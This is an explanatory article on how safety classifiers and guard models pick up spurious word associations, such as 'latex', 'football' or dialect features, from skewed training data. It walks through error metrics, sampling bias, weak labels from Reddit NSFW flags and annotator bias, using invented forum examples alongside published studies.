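# How safety classifiers learn spurious word associations from internet subcultures

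## What safety classifiers do and when a word association is spurious

A safety classifier is a model that scores text or images for harm. Its operator sets a threshold and blocks, hides or removes anything that scores above it. Most of these models learn from examples labeled harmful or harmless, and they pick up whatever features separate the two groups. Sometimes one of those features is a word that a fandom, hobby or fashion scene uses harmlessly every day. If that word often appeared alongside harmful material in the training data, the classifier may treat it as a sign of harm in any context, so that harmless posts are blocked, hidden or removed.

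These words are the names of styles, materials, genres and roles that members of a subculture use routinely and harmlessly.

### Four kinds of classifier

Toxicity scorers rate how abusive a comment is. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it uses the same notion of toxicity.

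Sexual-content filters, often labelled "NSFW" ("not safe for work"), look for nudity and sexual material in images or text. Different filters screen uploads, prompts typed into image generators, or the pictures used to train those generators. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) ran three image detectors for an open dataset of about 104 million images and removed any picture that any of them flagged.

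Guard models check the prompts or answers of an AI system. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are all language models adapted for this. Such a model typically reads a list of harm categories together with the text and writes out a verdict. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for cases that depend on the policy in force. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller guard model that scores all its categories in one pass and has 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion for its competitors.

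Corpus filters remove unwanted text from the data used to train language models. The simplest are blocklists, which drop any page containing a listed word. Others are trained classifiers, such as HateBERT, which learned from posts in communities that Reddit had banned for abusive content. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that combines both methods. A blocklist of biology terms picks out suspicious documents with little compute, and a classifier then checks those documents to reduce false alarms. A wrong flag at this stage keeps the text out of the training data but doesn't hide anyone's post.

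The kinds overlap in practice. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective, built for comment sections, to filter training text.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score becomes a decision only when it is compared with a threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues found researchers using thresholds such as 0.7 without explaining the choice. Jigsaw normalised Perspective scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real forum, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of comments with that score are toxic.

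An invented example makes the error measures concrete. A fashion forum bans explicit sexual content and allows talk about any kind of clothing. Moderators read 10,000 posts and find 500 that break the rule. The forum's classifier, with its threshold at 0.5, sorts the same posts like this:

| Invented forum | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 380 | 9,120 | 9,500 |
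| Total | 830 | 9,170 | 10,000 |

The 380 harmless posts that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 50 harmful posts it missed are false negatives. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 450 of 830, or 54%. Recall, the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, is 450 of 500, or 90%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it flags, is 380 of 9,500, or 4%. Many papers combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.68 here.

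Raising the threshold normally reduces false positives but lowers recall, and keeping recall high can mean flagging a lot of harmless text. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) compares text filters for image prompts, with each threshold set to catch 95% of the sexual prompts. Averaged over two test settings, OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 40% of the clean prompts, and an open NSFW text classifier flagged about 91%.

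Precision also depends on how common harm is. If half of the test set were harmful, the invented classifier's precision would rise from 54% to 96%, with the same recall and false positive rate. Real systems show the same effect. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares a Polish classifier of that name with several others on 3,000 real user prompts, few of them harmful. Bielik Guard had a precision of 77.7%, compared with 11.4% for a small version of Qwen3Guard, which wrongly flagged about 17% of the prompts. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish classifier, notes that such broad detectors can still get good F1 scores on benchmarks, because a much larger share of the text in benchmarks is harmful. One of the paper's own test sets is 43.7% harmful and another is entirely harmful.

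The harm a false positive does depends on how the flag is used. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that a classifier had rated severely harmful. The audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, including source code and chemical safety sheets. These errors did little harm in that project because a flag only added a written reflection to the document, but the same classifier would be unsuitable for content moderation, where a flag can lead to harmless text being removed.

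### When an association is spurious

A word is associated with harm when knowing that the word is present changes the probability of harm. Write *w* for the word. In the training data the association exists if

P_train(harm | *w*) ≠ P_train(harm).

It is spurious if the link is absent or much weaker where the classifier works:

P_use(harm | *w*) ≈ P_use(harm).

Suppose the invented forum's classifier learned from 100,000 scraped posts, 10% of them harmful. The word "latex" appeared in 1,000 of the 100,000 posts, and 800 of those 1,000 were harmful, so in training the word raised the probability of harm from 10% to 80%. On the forum, "latex" appears in 200 of the 10,000 posts, mostly about dresses and how to care for them, and 10 of the 200 are harmful. That is 5%, the same as the forum's overall rate, so the word carries no information about harm there.

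Researchers define spurious correlations differently. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that occurs with the label but does not predict it, and that can occur with several labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it ties the label to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task as intended. Some such correlations exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from distorted sampling, such as careless scraping. The invented latex case is a sampling error.

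The difference matters when a link holds on the live platform as well as in training. For example, names of ethnic groups may appear in many abusive comments in both places because those groups attract abuse. By the probabilities above, the link is not spurious, but it is still irrelevant to whether a given comment is abusive, and acting on it punishes the people under attack. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews how researchers use the term and identifies four standards: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it carries over to new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it does social harm. The probability test covers only the second standard, but anyone with labelled posts from both training and the live platform can apply it.

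### Correlation, reliance and real evidence

A word may correlate with harm in a dataset, and a model trained on that data may rely on the word, but neither fact establishes whether the word is real evidence of harm. That depends on what the word means. A spurious association that a trained model relies on is called a shortcut.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses film reviews to show the difference between genuine and spurious word associations. Many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, so "Spielberg" correlates with praise. The paper's simple logistic regression classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights, so its reliance on each word is visible. It gave "Spielberg" a strong positive weight. This association is spurious because the name itself is not praise, and it would raise the score of a review even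 if the Spielberg film was bad. The classifier also gave the name of the action star Steven Seagal a stronger negative weight than the word "failure".

Wang and Culotta call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. To estimate this from existing text, they took each sentence containing the word and looked for the most similar context without it. They then averaged the difference between the two labels:

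τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here *s* is a sentence containing the word, *s** is its closest match, N is the number of such sentences, and each label y is 1 (positive) or −1 (negative). One sentence called it "refreshing" to see a certain kind of film and was positive. Its match, which used "rare", was negative, so the difference was 2. A sentence about Spielberg's direction matched one about the direction of someone called Kevin. Both were positive, so the difference was 0.

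Good matches are often unavailable, so Wang and Culotta fed this average, the closeness of the matches and several other features into a second model that sorts words into spurious and genuine. It needed only 200 to 300 hand-labelled words. Across two sets of reviews and two sets of toxic comments, it ranked a spurious word above a genuine one between 66% and 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The hand labels were fairly reliable, with 96% raw agreement between two annotators. Most of their disagreements involved knowledge of slang and abbreviations, so people outside a subculture may misjudge its words.

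They then deleted the words most likely to be spurious and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose by up to 20% on Wikipedia comments and up to 30% on tweets, but only for sentences where those words had misled the classifier. In the film and book reviews, performance fell by about 20% on sentences where the words had suggested the correct label, and overall performance gradually declined. An ordinary test set contains the same correlations as the training set, so a classifier that relies on them scores better on it.

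Reliance on word associations is harder to see in larger models. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) compared three guard models with a blocklist of sexual words on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Agreement with the blocklist, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was about 0.25 for Llama Guard and 0.50 for both Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge. A kappa of 0.50 is high for systems that are supposed to read in context. It doesn't prove that they rely on the words alone, since a careful reader would also agree with the blocklist wherever sexual words came with sexual content.

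### Why words of style and genre are at risk

Much community vocabulary also appears in material that a filter is meant to catch. Horror fans write about blood, corpses and killers, and so do people making threats. Latex is used for gloves, stage costumes and evening dresses, and it also features in adult photography. Furry art shows animal characters with human traits. Much of it is cartoons, mascots and costume designs, but adult drawings circulate under the same label. These words identify an item's material or genre, not whether it breaks a rule. If the scraped examples come mainly from the adult or violent side, a classifier is unlikely to learn to distinguish harmless uses from those that break a rule.

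Published errors follow this pattern. Aubin and colleagues found that images just above the cut-off of one of their detectors were mostly mild or entirely safe, with the nudity typically in sculptures and paintings. Zaratiana and colleagues read through GLiGuard's mistakes and found that it had marked a worry about money as a crime because the writer talked of having to "burn it down". Blocklists can also include genre titles on purpose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a list that included "The Terminator" to remove stories and essays about misbehaving AI from a training corpus. The researchers required the list to catch all 230 known examples while removing less than 10% of the corpus. Because they prioritized recall, the list also caught technical documents and essays on software, biology and military matters.

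### The written policy decides what counts as an error

None of these counts means anything without a rule that says what is harmful. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, separate three rules that moderation datasets usually blend into a single label:

- The appearance rule makes a text unsafe if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Mild or passing mentions are safe.
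- The intention rule makes it unsafe if the author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- The demonstration rule makes it unsafe if it gives practical instructions for such behaviour.

A horror story full of graphic wounds breaks only the appearance rule. A question about how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the intention rule but not the demonstration rule, because it provides no instructions. Whether a flag on either text is correct depends on which rule the platform wrote down.

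Zhang and colleagues gave the rules, one at a time, to four general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the appearance rule, the models caught 83% to 94% of the unsafe texts in a set of public news-site comments but classified only 57% to 63% of all the texts correctly. Most of the errors were false positives. At least one model flagged a harmless joke about "stan culture", slang for intense fandom, that contained the word "toxic" and a mild swear word. The models also mixed up the rules. When the intention and demonstration rules called for different answers on real chatbot conversations, the models got both answers right in only 6% to 17% of cases.

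The labels behind these figures came from another language model, GPT-4.1, which scored each text on six features. Fixed formulas then turned those scores into labels. Five human annotators checked 200 texts, and their majority view matched the appearance labels 82% of the time. Any two annotators agreed with each other on appearance only 70% of the time, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are on texts that people also disagree about. The general tendency to overreact to surface wording looks reliable because it held across all four models, but the exact error rates are less reliable.

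The same caution applies to audits in which people judge something different from what the classifier is meant to detect. In a study by Stranisci and colleagues, two student annotators said they would keep 91.3% of what guard models had flagged. The annotators were deciding whether to remove a document, while the guard models were applying their developers' lists of harms. The 500 sentences also deliberately over-represented cases where the systems disagreed. The figure is therefore evidence of a large gap between the systems and these two readers, but it is not a false positive rate.

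The invented fashion forum clearly allows clothing. The classifier flags 76 of the 190 harmless posts that mention latex (40%), compared with 3.3% of the harmless posts that don't, and all 76 flags are errors. If the forum instead banned any photo of clothing associated with fetish wear, regardless of the poster's intent, the same classifier would be correct to flag some of those same posts.

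## How scraped text links harmless words to harmful material

In the training data from the invented forum, 80% of posts that mentioned latex were harmful, compared with 5% on the forum itself. A gap like that can arise from where people look for harmful examples, before anyone labels a post or trains a model, so labeling every post correctly won't remove it.

### Harm is rare, so people go looking for it

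In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and had three annotators read each one. Across eight languages and four countries, an average of 0.7% were hateful. Of the 20,000 tweets in the Kenyan sample, 31 were hateful. Some harms are even rarer. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe OpenAI's 2022 moderation model and report that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm. At that rate, a team would have to read 25 million prompts to find 10,000 examples.

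Training on a random sample is also risky, because it contains so few harmful examples that a classifier can call everything harmless and be right almost every time. Dataset builders therefore raise the share of harmful examples. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined six widely used datasets of abusive posts and found that none was a pure random sample. Between 9.6% and 58.1% of the posts were abusive, while they quote an estimate of 0.1% to 3% for Twitter as a whole.

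Three of those datasets came from boosted random sampling, which starts with a random sample and adds posts that are likely to be abusive. For a large set of Wikipedia comments, for example, researchers added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The other three came from biased sampling, which does not start with a random sample. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 words and phrases that they expected to return abusive posts, and another team picked Facebook pages on topics that attract abuse.

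A cheaper method is to collect harmful examples in bulk from a forum or website known for them, often labeling them as harmful based on their source alone. The safe examples then have to come from somewhere else, so the two groups also differ in slang, hobbies, formatting and everything else that distinguishes their sources.

Dataset builders rarely know how far a search has skewed their data. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) reviews 63 datasets and points out that most researchers don't know how common their search words are in ordinary posts. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) warns that the words researchers use to find abuse may also be part of a particular group's everyday language. A search for such a word will also find the group's harmless posts, but a builder who keeps only the harmful results and takes safe examples from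 elsewhere will lose those posts.

### Balancing and sourcing

Collecting posts changes a word's apparent link to harm in two ways, which a second invented example can separate. In this example, a large platform has 1,000,000 posts, and 10,000 of them (1%) are harmful. "Latex" appears in 100 of the harmful posts and 1,900 of the harmless ones, so 5% of the posts containing it are harmful. Because that is above the overall rate, the word carries some information about harm on this platform, unlike on the invented forum, but 19 out of 20 posts that contain it are still harmless.

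The platform's engineers want equal numbers of harmful and safe examples. They haven't found most of the harmful posts on their platform yet, so they scrape 10,000 harmful examples from adult sites, where "latex" is a popular label, and take 10,000 safe posts from general discussion boards. The middle row of the table shows what they would have had by balancing the classes with only their own platform's posts.

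| Invented platform | Harmful posts | With "latex" | Harmless posts | With "latex" | Harmful share of "latex" posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All posts | 10,000 | 100 | 990,000 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Balanced, own posts | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 19 | 84% |
| Balanced, scraped posts | 10,000 | 400 | 10,000 | 20 | 95% |

Bayes' rule, written with odds, explains the three percentages:

P(harm | *w*) / P(harmless | *w*) = [P(harm) / P(harmless)] × [P(*w* | harm) / P(*w* | harmless)]

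The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the word occurs in harmful posts than in harmless ones. On the platform it is 1% divided by 0.19%, or 5.2. Balancing the classes doesn't change this ratio. It changes only the factor before it, from 1:99 to 1:1, which raises the harmful share of "latex" posts from 5% to 84%. Taking the harmful and safe examples from different sources raises the likelihood ratio itself from 5.2 to 20, because the word now occurs in 4% of the harmful examples and 0.2% of the safe ones.

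Balancing causes the bigger jump in this example, but it is easier to undo. It multiplies the odds for every word by the same amount, so engineers who know the true rate of harm can divide the odds by 99 to reverse it. For "latex", this gives the correct 5% in the dataset made of the platform's own posts, but about 17% in the scraped dataset, more than three times the correct figure. No general correction removes the remaining error, because its size depends on the word and on which sites the engineers scraped.

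Builders also have reasons besides convenience to balance a training set. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey, cites work by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko showing that changing the ratio of offensive to normal examples trades false positives against false negatives. A team that fears missed harm more than wrongful removals may knowingly accept a balanced set. A skewed choice of sources is much harder to accept knowingly, because the team can't see the skew until someone counts words.

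### Counting words: mutual information

The usual way to count is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(*w*, harm) = log₂ [ P(*w*, harm) / (P(*w*) × P(harm)) ]

A score of 0 means no association, and a positive score means the word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. In the invented platform's scraped training set, 400 of the 20,000 posts (2%) are harmful and contain "latex". The word occurs in 2.1% of all posts, and half of all posts are harmful. The fraction inside the logarithm is therefore 0.02 / (0.021 × 0.5), or 1.9, and the PMI is 0.93.

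PMI overrates rare words. Suppose that a misspelling occurs in just two of the 20,000 posts and both are harmful. Its PMI is 1, higher than that of "latex", although two posts prove nothing and will hardly affect the classifier. Local mutual information (LMI) corrects for this by multiplying the score by how often the word and the label occur together:

LMI(*w*, harm) = P(*w*, harm) × PMI(*w*, harm)

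With LMI, "latex" scores 0.0186 and the misspelling 0.0001. Sorting the vocabulary by LMI puts "latex" near the top, along with other common words that appear mostly under one label.

PMI and LMI rank words within a dataset, but neither is suitable for comparing datasets. On the invented platform as a whole, the PMI of "latex" with harm is 2.3, compared with 0.93 in the training set, even though nearly all the platform's latex posts are harmless. This happens because PMI can never exceed log₂(1/P(harm)), which is 1 when half of the posts are harmful and 6.6 when 1% are. The likelihood ratio is a better measure of whether a word's link to harm got stronger between the platform and the training set.

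The scores also don't reflect what words mean. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) used a normalised version of PMI, with a maximum of 1, to list words associated with particular groups in a large set of online comments. The list for the label "Muslim" included expected words such as "mosque" (0.65) and "quran" (0.63), but "world" (0.71) and "europe" (0.70) scored higher. Someone has to read such a list and decide which entries make sense.

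Schäfer and colleagues report a much milder skew in one dataset, where 61% of toxic comments mentioned a gender, religion, ethnicity or other identity, compared with 40% of the rest. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Part of the difference presumably reflects real abuse of those groups.

### Football and the abuse datasets

Collecting text by keyword search can make a harmless topic look like a sign of abuse. Seven years ago, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in two Twitter datasets by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with abuse. In the dataset closer to a random sample, the top ten were swear words, slurs and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which came from keyword searches, the top ten included "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "sport" and "driver". The searches had brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, a large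 number of them sexist, but few ordinary tweets about football.

Wiegand and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on that dataset and tested it on 500 new tweets, chosen at random from those that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of the roughly 350 flags were wrong.

The same words had inflated the classifier's test scores. When the researchers removed 25 topic words such as "announcer" from the data, its F1 score on held-out tweets from the same dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7. They had picked these words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, by hand from the 100 most correlated with abuse, so the data probably contained more like them. Removing the 17 search terms lowered the score to 76.3. Some of these terms were associated with abuse ("WomenAgainstFeminism") and others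 with its absence ("gamergate"), which suggests that each search returned a different mix of people and opinions.

The searches had skewed authorship as well as topic. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on these tweets can learn the habits of three people, including the harmless words they often use. This matters for small subcultures, where a few prolific posters can supply most of the text a scraper finds.

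The other datasets built by biased sampling had similar distortions. In one, almost 80% of the 256 posts containing the word "Jew" were abusive, and "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors of abuse, because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. In another, common Arabic first names correlated strongly with abuse.

The choice of search words also affects the kind of error that results. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three datasets and finds that the one collected by searching for slurs has the most profanity and the smallest share of real abuse relative to merely offensive posts. Searching for slurs brings in plenty of harmless swearing, which annotators can label as harmless. But when Waseem and Hovy searched for contentious topics, they also collected posts about football, almost all of which were abusive.

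Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that the six datasets differed in source as well as sampling, since some came from Wikipedia, some from Twitter and some from Facebook. They therefore drew both kinds of sample from Wikipedia comments, then did the same with comments from the Civil Comments platform. The F1 score for detecting abuse was lower on the topic-based samples both times, at 52 compared with 66 for Wikipedia and 29 compared with 34 for Civil Comments. But the gap between the two collections was larger than either of these differences, and Razo and Kübler concluded that where the text comes from can matter more than how it is sampled.

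Their point is a fair objection to blaming keywords for every difference between datasets. It is a weaker objection to the football result, because they measured overall scores and did not test whether the classifiers flagged harmless posts on the chosen topics. If anything, it strengthens the case against taking harmful and safe examples from different sites.

The recent study most similar to the football study is by Tonneau and colleagues, although it tests topics rather than single words. They ran publicly available hate speech detectors on their random tweets and on the academic datasets that researchers normally use for testing. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this drop occurs because hate is rare in a random sample, which lowers precision.

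In the same study, Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups that academic datasets concentrate on with the groups that hateful tweets attacked. Political hatred made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German tweets, but in most languages and countries the academic datasets covered politics much less than the tweets did. Detectors performed better when the match was closer (a correlation of 0.76 across 12 languages and countries), while the amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. This is what one would expect if detectors learn the subjects that dataset builders searched for, although 12 data points are not many and the detectors date from 2024 or earlier.

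The researchers found that some of the harmless tweets with the highest hate scores quoted hateful language to report it, while others were a few letters away from being hateful, such as a complaint that emigration is a catastrophe.

### Captions written for search engines

Image filters learn from pictures paired with text. At web scale, that text is usually "alt text", a description that website owners can attach to an image for people who can't see it. LAION, a German non-profit, collected billions of these pairs from Common Crawl. Buschek and Thorp argue in *Models All The Way Down* that the captions in LAION-5B, the largest of these collections, mostly describe what site owners want search engines to see. About 140 million pairs come from Shopify shops, whose owners often write alt text to rank higher in Google's results. Another 155 million come from Pinterest.

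LAION kept an image and its caption if CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, scored the pair high enough. This check removes captions that have little to do with the picture, but it doesn't filter out words that sellers of adult material attach to their pictures because people search for them.

Adult sites have the same reason as shops to choose popular words. *Flattening Fantasies* (Chandio, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the titles of 5.4 million videos on xHamster, one of the most visited pornography sites. Most uploaders there are pseudonymous users, who often repost existing videos with new titles and tags to suit demand. The tags include ordinary words such as "plumber", and 182 of the site's 981 categories are nationalities. Uploaders had tagged almost 216,000 videos as German. The study is about stereotypes, not classifiers, but anyone who scrapes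 a site like this for sexual examples also collects many words for jobs and nationalities. The safe examples then need to contain enough of the same words to compensate.

For *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed harmless words into a search tool for LAION-400M, a general collection of about 414 million image-text pairs. Queries such as "nun", "Latina", "aunty" and even "big" returned pornography. The tool used CLIP to find matches, so the fault might have been in the search and not the data. To check, the researchers counted 16,766 captions that contained "nun". In 16.4% of these, the caption or web address also contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot". The figure was 28.2% for "Latina" and 34.1% for "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia.

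These percentages are rough. A plain text search for "hot" may also match "photo" and "hotel", and Birhane and colleagues said that proper filtering would need much better techniques. They did not report the same count for all captions, so the figures can't be turned into PMI scores. LAION's own tags, which came from CLIP, marked only 273 of the 2,761 suspicious "nun" pairs as unsafe and rated 1,623 as unlikely to be unsafe. Either the tags missed a lot of pornography or the word search caught a lot of harmless pictures, and probably both. The search results are stronger evidence, because the researchers could see the images. They also found the reverse problem, ordinary pictures with sexual or offensive terms in their captions, which would train a filter to flag harmless images.

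The names of some groups are themselves linked to sexual material in scraped text. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) used a topic classifier to sort the LAION-400M captions that mention sexual identities. Sexual subjects were prominent for many of the terms. Even for "heterosexuality" the most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn", apparently because the word is used to label a type of video. The researchers considered filtering the sexual material out of the training data, but estimated that this could also remove nearly half of the instances of some identity terms.

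That audit was a short demonstration without accuracy figures for its classifiers. Díaz and colleagues note that any such analysis inherits the biases of the models it uses. For example, a topic classifier that had learned to treat "queer" as a sexual word would exaggerate the association it was supposed to measure.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger audit of the same collection. The researchers used image models to find nearly 200 million people in the images and label them by apparent gender and ethnicity. Among images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, people labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common as in the whole collection, and people labelled Black were about one and a half times as common. The ethnicity labels matched the test set only 87% of the time, but labelling errors alone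 are unlikely to explain an effect of this size.

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether associations in the data reappear in models. For thousands of words for jobs, roles and traits, they measured how often the captioned images showed women and how strongly trained models linked each word with women. The associations in the data accounted for roughly 60% to 70% of the variation between words in the models' associations, both in versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M and in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a related collection. They had too few examples to draw a conclusion about ethnicity. None of these models is a safety classifier, but CLIP produced LAION's safety tags, so such associations can pass directly into filters.

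### What OpenAI found in its own data

Few companies have described how their training data led a classifier to misjudge a particular phrase. Markov and colleagues did so for OpenAI, and their account is more instructive because the company did not rely mainly on keywords or forums for examples. The team took random text from its own services, scored it with the latest version of the model, and sent annotators a mix of random items, high-scoring items and items the model was unsure about. In a test of this method, about 40% of the selected items were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

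Harmful and harmless examples gathered like this come from the same stream of text. A harmless post that the model wrongly flags also has a good chance of reaching an annotator, who will label it safe, so the method should weaken false associations over time. Keyword searches don't correct these associations unless the builder also collects harmless posts with the same words.

Markov and colleagues also added public datasets, partly to get the first versions of their model working, and the model learned word associations from them. It tended to score the phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. The training data contained 21 examples with that phrase, all from a published set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, and 17 of them were labelled undesired. Most were threats or insults. One of the four safe examples warned that threatening to kill all immigrants would lead to jail. Markov and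 colleagues suggest that this imbalance possibly caused the error. They then searched for other overlearned phrases by deleting words from training examples until the score dropped.

Seventeen out of 21 is 81%, close to the share that balancing alone produced for "latex" on the invented platform. The small count is more worrying than the percentage. If the explanation is right, a classifier can learn to link a phrase to harmful material from only a couple of dozen appearances in a training set of many thousands of examples, and the name of a small music scene or a style of costume may not appear much more often than that.

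Before the model's release, staff who tried to make it fail found that it gave high hate scores to text containing a "#" sign. Many of the hateful training examples came from academic datasets made up entirely of short tweets, where hashtags are common, while prompts on OpenAI's own services were usually much longer. The sign itself has no hateful meaning, so the model had most likely learned to use it to recognize posts from Twitter. The team responded by adding synthetic examples and adjusting the mix of sources.

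## How labelling marks a community's ordinary language as harmful

Skewed sources distort a dataset even when every label is correct. Labelling can add a separate error by marking as harmful posts that break no rule. This happens when nobody reads the post, when the person labelling it doesn't know the community, or when a category is broad enough to include harmless material.

### Labels taken from a forum's adult flag

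A weak label is based only on an easily obtained signal, such as a keyword or the forum a post came from. Weak labelling is easy on Reddit because the site is divided into communities called subreddits, and moderators can mark a whole subreddit as NSFW. A dataset builder can then label every post from marked subreddits harmful and every post from unmarked ones safe without reading any of them.

Suppose the engineers of the invented platform do this instead of scraping adult sites. One of the adult-flagged forums they use is about latex clothing. It supplies 600 of their 10,000 harmful examples, and 500 of those contain the word "latex". In 300 of the 500, members discuss sizes, repairs or how to wash a dress, but all 500 are labelled harmful. The safe examples include another 20 posts with the word. As a result, 96% of the posts containing "latex" are labelled harmful (500 of 520), though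 someone who read them would judge only 38% to be harmful (200 of 520).

Other words from the forum, such as "talc", "zip" and "polish", would probably also appear mostly under the harmful label, so a classifier can reduce its training error by associating the forum's whole vocabulary with harm.

A forum's NSFW flag is a poor guide to its posts, partly because moderators set it for many reasons. In June 2023, moderators protesting against Reddit's new fees for automated access marked their communities NSFW because Reddit doesn't show ads on such pages. The motor racing forum r/formula1 marked itself and all its posts NSFW but still banned pornography, according to Vice's *Reddit Moderators Are Protesting by Changing Their Communities to NSFW*. Its moderators gave the danger of crashes as their reason. PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk 2077 subreddit gives Reddit the finger by designating itself NSFW*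 reported that nude pictures of the game's characters soon dominated r/cyberpunkgame, a video game forum. Anyone who used the flag to collect sexual examples that month would have gathered racing posts from r/formula1 along with the nude pictures from r/cyberpunkgame.

The protest was exceptional, and Reddit opposed it. Techdirt's *Reddit Experiments With Removing Mods, Blocking Attempts To Switch Subs To NSFW* (2023) quotes a company spokesman saying that marking a community NSFW incorrectly breaks the site's rules. Flags can also be missing where one might expect them. Engadget's *Reddit blames bug after banning more than 90 NSFW subreddits* mentions r/transgender_surgeries and r/cubancigars, which allowed NSFW posts but didn't carry the tag. A classifier builder who relied on flags would label everything in those two forums safe.

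People who install a finished classifier often can't tell whether its labels came from a flag. Hugging Face's *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification* documents NSFW_text_classifier, a public model that sorts text into NSFW and safe. It gives the training data as 14,317 Reddit posts downloaded through the site's API, but doesn't name the subreddits or explain how the posts were labelled, so they could have weak labels or labels from careful readers. It defines NSFW as text considered "inappropriate and unprofessional", which is much broader than sexual content. The sample input is a sarcastic remark about someone humiliating themselves in public, which the model scores 0.999 for NSFW.

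The same developer published a similar model whose Hugging Face page does name a source, 19,604 posts from the Comprehensive Abusiveness Detection Dataset. The page also links to the paper on that dataset, so a user who doubts the labels can consult it.

### Annotators from outside the community

Paying people to read every post avoids the forum-flag error, but the readers may not know how the writer's community talks. The best-known evidence concerns dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets, about 125,000 in all, that crowd workers had labelled for offensive, abusive or hateful language. They used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Tweets with a higher estimate were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in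 one collection (correlation 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. One marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. These rates cover only tweets that the crowd workers had labelled inoffensive, so they leave out any harmless tweets that the workers had mislabelled.

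A correlation can't show that the workers were wrong, because one dialect's tweets might have contained more real abuse, especially in the collection that started from a list of hate speech terms. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which new workers rated 1,351 of the tweets. Some workers saw only the text, while others were also told the tweet's likely dialect or asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text gave a clear "yes" to whether the tweet could offend anyone in 42.5% of their ratings of African American English tweets. The share was 33.1% among workers told the likely dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider race.

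The tweets were the same in each condition, so the original ratings must have been higher partly because workers lacked information about the writer. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower ratings are not necessarily correct.

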